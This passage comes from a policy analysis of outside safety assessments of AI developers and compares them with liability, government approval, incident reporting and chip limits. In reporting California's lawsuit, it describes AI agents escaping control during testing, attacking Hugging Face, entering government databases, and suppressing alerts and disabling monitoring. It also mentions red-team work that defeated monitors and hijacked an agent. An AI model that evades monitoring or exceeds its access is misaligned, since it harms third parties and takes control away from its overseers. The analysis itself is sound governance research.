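METR has very different rights at the two companies, which suggests that the developer determines how independent an assessment is more than the assessor does. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the selected training run, but it can't use this assessment to look for similar problems elsewhere in the company.

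Apollo's terms also allow OpenAI to limit a report without vetoing it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal weakens its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said. OpenAI may also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, though it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

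Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. That may well make the models safer, but it isn't a check on OpenAI. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's planned follow-on study in early 2027 comes closest, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a broader complaint, that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

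Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the programme a retreat from what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, employees who might talk to an assessor now have a reason to be careful.

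OpenAI points to the lack of standards for embedded assessments and also defends the access it gives. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. This is a reasonable defence of starting with pilots, but a weaker one of the limits, because Anthropic had published broader terms a month earlier, when there were no standards either.

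Even with Anthropic's terms, six people may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team that size will spend most of its time trying to keep up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' resident examiners in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them. Unlike METR, bank examiners also have a legal right to be there.

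The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had the same problem. According to Mother Jones, three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Longer access would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem if the number of AI agents at a developer grows faster than the number of people examining them.

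By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, METR's position at Anthropic has some features of AAL-3, including payment from outside the company, but METR lacks the power to examine everything. OpenAI's pilots give deeper technical access than AAL-1 requires but cover too little of the company to be a full AAL-2 audit.

### Has an independent assessor ever said no?

METR's record is some evidence against the simplest version of the conflict-of-interest argument. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other outside evaluator.

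METR has also criticised developers' security. Its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

But Anthropic had reason to choose a respected critic after the summer's incidents, and a less famous evaluator might not have got through the same review. The public also doesn't see the assessments that a developer refused to allow. METR's earlier work with OpenAI shows that a developer can control both what an evaluator publishes and the scope of its recommendations. METR (2025) disclosed that when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of the open-weight model gpt-oss, its non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve its post. METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI had limited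 their scope in advance.

METR has since tried to make this kind of control more visible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but the statement would make it harder for a company to remove the main evidence quietly.

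### Government institutes, licensed firms and non-profits

Government institutes are strongest on national security. Their staff can get security clearances and compare the information a model provides with classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. They can also be very good at technical work. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

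The institutes don't rely on developers for income, but they need their cooperation as long as testing is voluntary. They also answer to politicians. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, a few months after a change of president, and shifted its attention to national security and American competitiveness. Civil service salaries probably limit the institutes' capacity, because the people they need can earn much more at a developer.

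Licensed private firms could grow faster, since they can charge fees that cover high salaries. California's independent verification organisations would be an example, but the state hasn't designated any yet. Accounting firms know how to examine a company's records and controls, while smaller specialists know how to test a model, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work together under one lead auditor. Licensed private firms would be the most exposed to the conflict of interest over repeat business. Licensing helps only if the state inspects the firms' work and is prepared to revoke their licences.

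Non-profits such as METR have much of the relevant expertise and don't depend on fees, but they are small and probably have few people with high-level security clearances. They may also share their donors' views about AI. A group whose donors believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous could be too harsh in its assessments, and a developer could fairly ask who checks the group's work.

Security is a problem for all three. METR restricts its researchers to records of the models they are authorised to see and requires physical security keys to log in (METR, 2026). Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. A government institute may be better protected against spies, but it is also a more obvious target.

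Who should carry out an assessment probably depends on what is being assessed. A government institute should test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the test may be secret. Licensed firms could check whether a company followed its framework, which resembles ordinary auditing, as long as somebody else assigns and inspects the firms. Non-profits seem best suited to open-ended searches for problems that no standard covers. For the largest developers, it would be worth paying two assessors to examine some of the same material separately, since a large difference between their reports would show that at least one had missed something.

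### Capture and barriers to entry

Critics worry that any of these assessors could end up serving the industry, a problem economists call capture. It can happen even to a body created to prevent it, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits of US public companies. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff who helped it find out in advance which of its audits the board would inspect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

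AI auditing may be more vulnerable, because there are few experts and many have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Excluding all of them would remove much of the knowledge auditors need. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of developers work on narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, and would publish everyone's financial ties. This is a reasonable compromise, though it does little about assessors who hope to work for the developer later. A waiting period after the audit would address that more directly, but it would also discourage good people from becoming auditors.

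Developers can also influence the rules before any audit starts. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, says they may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Badly timed tests do waste effort, but if this becomes the accepted standard, a company could avoid being assessed at an awkward time by deciding that the results would not be useful.

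Audits may also protect large companies from competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some AI executives want regulation because it would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers. He invests in start-ups that would have to compete with that cartel, but the concern is reasonable because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $500,000 audit would take a quarter of the annual budget of a start-up that spends $2 million.

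The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as the American state laws do with their $500 million revenue threshold. A company at that threshold would spend about 0.12% of its revenue on an AAL-1 audit, even at the top of the price range. But revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, because a small, well-funded company could train a very capable model before it sells anything. A government could instead use the levy on larger companies to pay for such a company's first audit.

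Licensing can also limit the market to a few auditors. Andersen's collapse reduced the Big Five accounting firms to four, and regulators have since had to consider what would happen to clients if they shut down another firm. California would face the same problem from the start if it designated only two or three verification organisations. It could keep the market more open by licensing different skills separately, so that a small team of biologists could qualify to test biological risks without auditing a whole company.

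## How do assessments compare with liability, government approval and incident reporting?

Liability can make a developer pay for harm, and government approval can keep a model off the market, but both work badly when courts and regulators lack reliable facts. Most of these tools therefore complement assessments more than they compete with them. There is decent evidence from medicine, aviation and finance that some of these tools work, but very little so far from frontier AI.

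### California's case against OpenAI

Liability applies after someone has suffered harm. Its main advantage is that the state doesn't need to know in advance which precautions a developer should take, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has its own reason to find out. But a court has to establish who caused the harm and which legal duty they broke, and the injured people bear the loss in the meantime.

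On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. No court has ruled on either claim.

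The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Agents also allegedly got into foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

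OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

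OpenAI cites the independent report in its defence, while the state uses the company's own research against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had earlier called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Such disclosures help other developers, but prosecutors can also quote them against the company.

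OpenAI's published statements about safety probably matter more to the case than any test. The state says the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. Neither the claim that OpenAI misled people nor the nuisance claim requires a failed audit. If OpenAI had promised nothing, the first claim would be much weaker, though the nuisance claim would largely survive.

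The state's complaint objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections during experiments. Good evaluators often have to do the same, so this objection could cause trouble for them. A court could avoid discouraging such tests by asking whether the test environment was secure and whether anyone was monitoring it.

The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. But in 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, because it counted the company's misleading communications separately. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change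 how it tests models, and a court order on testing could matter more than the money.

Such an order may take years to obtain. California counties and cities began suing lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Other lawsuits focus on the quality of testing itself. In a private case, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "compressed months of safety testing into a single week" to release GPT-4o quickly. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and accuses them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. These are also only allegations, but they show that plaintiffs can use skipped or ignored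 tests as evidence too.

Medicine offers some evidence that liability changes behaviour. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, compared births in American states before and after changes to malpractice law. Complications of labour fell where states made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm, and rose where states capped damages for pain and suffering. But hospitals deliver many babies and can afford to pay for most mistakes. Liability deters less well when a disaster is rare and would cost more than the company owns, because the company can't lose more than that.

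### Approval before release, with a deadline

Government approval requires the most from a state, because officials must judge a danger before it has hurt anyone. The delay burdens the developer and its customers, and taxpayers usually fund at least part of the review.

The American AI Security Act, Josh Gottheimer's bill for a 30-day NSA review, would create such a system in the United States. He announced it on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. Before first releasing a covered model, and again after a substantial change, developers would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological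 weapons.

The NSA could extend its review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If a developer submitted a model on 1 March 2028, the NSA would have until 31 March, or 30 April with the extension, to recommend changes. After that, the developer could release the model even if the NSA hadn't finished its review.

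In effect, the government's silence would count as consent. Drug companies, by contrast, can't sell a new medicine just because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is slow. Gottheimer's rule would protect developers from agency delays, but it would also let unreviewed models through when the NSA had too few experts or too many models to test. That seems most likely when AI is progressing very rapidly.

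Deadlines may also make reviews worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. An NSA reviewer on day 59 would face similar pressure to finish. However, the reviewer could recommend a precaution and let the developer decide whether to adopt it or wait.

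In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Rep. Josh Gottheimer acknowledges that good actors work with the government, as they did after the Mythos announcement, but he doesn't trust every developer to do so. His bill still leaves a large gap because it only covers release. The Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a review limited to release wouldn't have prevented it.

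The bill is before two House committees and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. It also goes against President Trump's June order, which explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes an earlier Senate bill, now defunct, that would have created a federal review office and banned the release of risky models.

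Weaker versions of the idea make testing voluntary, at least at first. A House science committee bill, H.R. 9363, would let companies sign voluntary agreements for government evaluations (House Science Committee, 2026). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Nguyen and colleagues explain that developers would take part voluntarily at first, but review would become a condition of release in the United States once the process had been shown to work. This would give the testers time to learn their job before their decisions could block a product.

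The best-known evidence for government approval comes from medicine. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States. Kelsey's approach worked because the manufacturer could have answered her safety question with more research. For an advanced AI model, nobody may yet know which tests would answer the equivalent question.

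### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting requires much less foresight than approval. The state has to define what counts as an incident and have staff who can respond to reports, and the developer pays to detect and investigate its failures. A report can prevent a disaster if the first incident is a near miss.

The 80 losses of control show why a duty to report might help. The figure is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The public learned of it only because the attorney general was investigating. In September, ten members of the House, including the two who wrote the FRONTIER Act, said in writing that the country can't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.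 Senator Mark Warner has proposed better tracking of AI safety and security incidents through the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026).

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports, though. The company has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI didn't know for days that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. People also fail to report problems they do notice. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies, and the median study estimated that 94% of side effects from medicines went unreported.

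Aviation deals with this partly by protecting people who report. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Flying has become much safer since then, but so much else changed that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

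California's lawsuit creates the opposite incentive. If OpenAI's disclosures help the state win, other developers may search less thoroughly for incidents or describe them more vaguely. A state could reduce this problem by imposing lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and much higher ones for those it hides. It shouldn't offer complete immunity, because a company could then avoid paying for serious harm just by reporting it.

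Employees can report problems that their company doesn't disclose. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought about 17% to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial regulator. This suggests whistleblower protection is worth having even where audits are compulsory. People who speak up often suffer for it and can lose their careers, so the protection has to be credible. NPR reports that California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from raising safety concerns.

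### Publishing, insuring and buying

Disclosure leaves the judgement to customers, researchers and journalists. The developer pays to write the documents, and the state has to know what information readers need. The U.S. Congress is considering this approach in the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which would require federal officials to set disclosure rules within a year.

The evidence for disclosure is weaker than supporters once thought. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the policy with more data and found no reliable effect, partly because a salmonella outbreak had distorted the earlier comparison. AI system cards are also far harder to understand than restaurant grades.

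In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Publishing the framework made the complaint possible but didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken the law.

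An insurer can demand precautions before it sells a policy and charge careless companies more. If the law made insurance compulsory, insurers would do much of the risk assessment, but the state would have to decide how much cover to require, and victims would bear any losses above the policy's limit. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. Insurers can compete by selling cheap policies with few conditions, and those that cover AI have hardly any records of past losses to use in setting prices.

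A government can also set conditions for what it buys. It needs to know only what it wants from the product, and suppliers can refuse the contract if they think compliance costs too much. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced in October, would bar agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models. Agencies could apply this condition without testing anything, because it depends on where a model comes from. A government could also require an outside evaluation or a bias test. Such conditions don't apply to products the government doesn't buy, and there is little evidence on whether they have made AI products safer.

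### Limits on chips and computing power

Limits on computing power apply earlier than most other instruments, before a developer has trained a model. Officials need to know where the chips are and who is using them, but not what the model would be able to do, so the limits work even if a model would hide its abilities. Chip makers, cloud companies and the buyers they turn away bear most of the burden.

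American law mainly restricts which countries can buy advanced chips, not how much computing a domestic developer may use. In June 2026, a coalition letter promoted by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) called on Congress to require location checks on advanced chips and to make cloud companies verify their customers. The second measure is meant to close a loophole that lets someone who can't buy a restricted chip rent access to one through an American company (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026).

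Smuggling weakens these controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought 10,000 to several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the previous year. Chinese developers have kept producing strong models, though they might have done better with more chips. A limit on computing is also crude, since it treats a model for studying proteins much like one for hacking. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same chips.

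The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | When it acts | What the state must know | Who bears the cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | Before or after release | What to test and what to do about the result | Usually the developer; sometimes donors or taxpayers | Good for pollution audits in Gujarat; mixed for bias; thin for frontier AI |
| Liability | After harm | Who caused it and which duty they broke | Victims at first, then a losing defendant | Some from medicine; California's case undecided |
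| Government approval | Before release | Whether the product is safe enough | Developers and users through delay; taxpayers or fee payers | Good in some drug cases, with real costs from delay |
| Incident reporting | After a failure or near miss | What counts as an incident | Mostly developers | Plausible in aviation; severe under-reporting in medicine |
| Whistleblower protection | When an employee speaks up | Whether the claim is true | Often the employee | Employees exposed more corporate frauds than auditors |
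| Public disclosure | At release or at set intervals | What readers need to see | Developers | Disputed for restaurants; helped in a few bias cases |
| Insurance | When the policy starts, and after harm | How much cover to require | Developers; victims above the limit | Mixed elsewhere; few loss records for AI |
| Procurement conditions | Before a government purchase | What the buyer wants | Suppliers, and taxpayers through prices | Little for AI |
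| Chip and computing limits | Before training | Where chips are and who uses them | Chip makers, cloud companies, excluded buyers | Unclear, with known evasion |

### What experts recommend

Surveys of experts show strong support for assessments. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading AI developers should do, and 51 replied. Of the respondents, 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release. The same share supported third-party audits, red-teaming and restrictions on use.

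For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures. The three that did best were incident reporting with sharing of security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective across all of the survey's four areas of risk. So the experts who favoured third-party audits didn't see them as an alternative to incident reporting.

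These results show legislators what informed people would recommend, but they aren't evidence that the measures work. Respondents had no record of audits reducing catastrophes to draw on. Some worked for developers or for organisations that sell or promote assessments, and people who accept an invitation to such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. It is also easy to agree that somebody else should do more testing. The 2023 survey's questions were about what developers should do, so the answers can't show whether a government would achieve more with an audit law or with liability.

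Medicine gives good reason for caution here. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

Surveys are more useful when respondents estimate how much a measure would change the risk. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a difficult test. With compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, that second estimate fell to 0.4%. These figures are opinions, but other experts can dispute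 a numerical estimate more easily than a statement of general approval.

Legislators' preferences are harder to measure. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, and a table from the American Action Forum describe federal AI bills one by one but don't count how many rely on assessments and how many on other measures. Such a count could mislead, because a single bill often combines several instruments and may never get a vote.

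### Do assessments crowd out stronger rules?

Some critics think assessments let politicians appear to act while avoiding harder decisions. When NTIA, a US government agency, asked for views on AI accountability, three advocacy groups (Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC) warned against relying primarily on audits. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes their view that such frameworks "tend to further empower industry leaders", burden small businesses and undercut regulators.

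The Great American AI Act is the best recent example for this argument. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft, published on 4 June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft justifies this by the federal government's need to establish "testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". The text of the draft would thus have substituted federal audits for state regulation of development, although states could still have regulated models after deployment.

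But in other cases the stronger rule failed first. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, a year before he signed the disclosure duties in SB 53. Without SB 53, the state might well have had no frontier AI law. Colorado dropped its compulsory impact assessments together with its duty to prevent discrimination. If assessments mainly served as an easy alternative to tougher rules, one would expect the state to have kept them.

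To test the claim properly, researchers would have to find out whether legislators gave up a stronger measure because an assessment was available. The draft federal act is close to such a case, but it hasn't passed, and its Democratic co-author is now working on a separate bill that would leave stricter state laws in place. Substitution seems to be a real risk mainly when a bill removes existing powers. An assessment duty that leaves other laws alone can delay stronger rules only by reducing political pressure for them, which is much harder to observe.

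### Do they supply facts that other instruments need?

Defenders of assessments say that courts, regulators and insurers can't do their jobs without them. This is clearly true of government approval, which is an assessment plus the power to act on it. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would start with the developer's own safety tests. Insurers also need an estimate of risk before they can set a price.

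The argument is only partly right about liability. A test done before an accident can show that a company knew about a danger, and a record of careful testing can show that it took the danger seriously. But California built much of its case on an attack, the company's statements and its admissions to investigators. An assessment also helps a court only if the court can obtain it, and in the Workday case the people suing couldn't see the bias tests that existed.

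Assessment findings also don't lead to action on their own. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports Bogen's point that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. The Gujarat experiment supports her point, since the factories there had reason to fear a regulator. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that no accountability system yet exists to turn findings about frontier models into changes in how companies deploy them.

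A government could link audits to enforcement by deciding in advance what happens after each kind of finding. If an auditor reports a serious security flaw, for example, the developer might have 30 days to fix it, after which the regulator could restrict the model. The regulator could then act without doing the audit itself, and the auditor would not need enforcement powers.

### Should a good audit protect a company in court?

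Some legislators have wanted to reduce liability for developers that pass an audit. This could persuade companies to volunteer for audits, and it would give them some certainty about what the law requires. But it may also give them less reason to take precautions that the audit doesn't cover.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage, and a $4 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. A developer that must pay for all the damage would add the safeguard, because it saves $5 million on average. If passing an audit halves the developer's liability, the safeguard saves only $2.5 million, and the developer is better off without it. But the developer would still add the safeguard if it were required to pass the audit. How well a liability shield works therefore depends on the audit standard, and standards for frontier AI are still poor.

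American law is cautious about letting a safety review block lawsuits, even when the government conducts the review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's full approval process. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warnings, even though the FDA had approved them. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a much weaker claim than the FDA to replace a court's judgement.

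Under California's SB 813, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. A legislature that wanted to give audited companies more protection could shield them only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish very bad conduct. Victims would still get compensation. A company should lose the protection if it hid information from the auditor, and it should have to show the court the full report.

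### Do they cost more than they save?

Opponents of mandatory testing argue that it delays useful products and helps foreign competitors. The argument is much stronger against government approval than against an annual audit, which doesn't delay a release and costs a large developer a tiny share of its revenue.

As a rough illustration, if a new model would bring its users and developer $2 billion a year in benefits, delaying it 30 days for a review would cost about $164 million. If the worst realistic outcome was a $100 billion disaster, the review would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that disaster by about one in 600, or 0.16 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the NSA could achieve that. The cost would be lower if the NSA tested the model while the developer was finishing its own checks, and higher if the model could have helped defenders fix security flaws during those 30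 days.

Slow government approval can do great harm, as it has with medicines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster drug reviews after 1992 had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had taken at most 56,000. But mistakenly approving an AI model could do more lasting damage than mistakenly approving a drug, because a model, unlike a drug, can't be recalled once its weights are public.

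Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that good rules encourage innovation. NTIA cites the researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who told Congress that brakes help people drive faster. Some evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* that moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, while very high costs reduced it.

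California's experience also gives slight support. The Los Angeles Times reports an estimate that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, although SB 53 had been in force since January. But about half of the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already there, and SB 53 requires little more than documents. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how a compulsory 30-day review would affect investment. Whether such a review would be worth the delay depends heavily on which models it covered, since a month's wait is easier to justify for a model that can break into hospital networks than for a minor update to a writing assistant.
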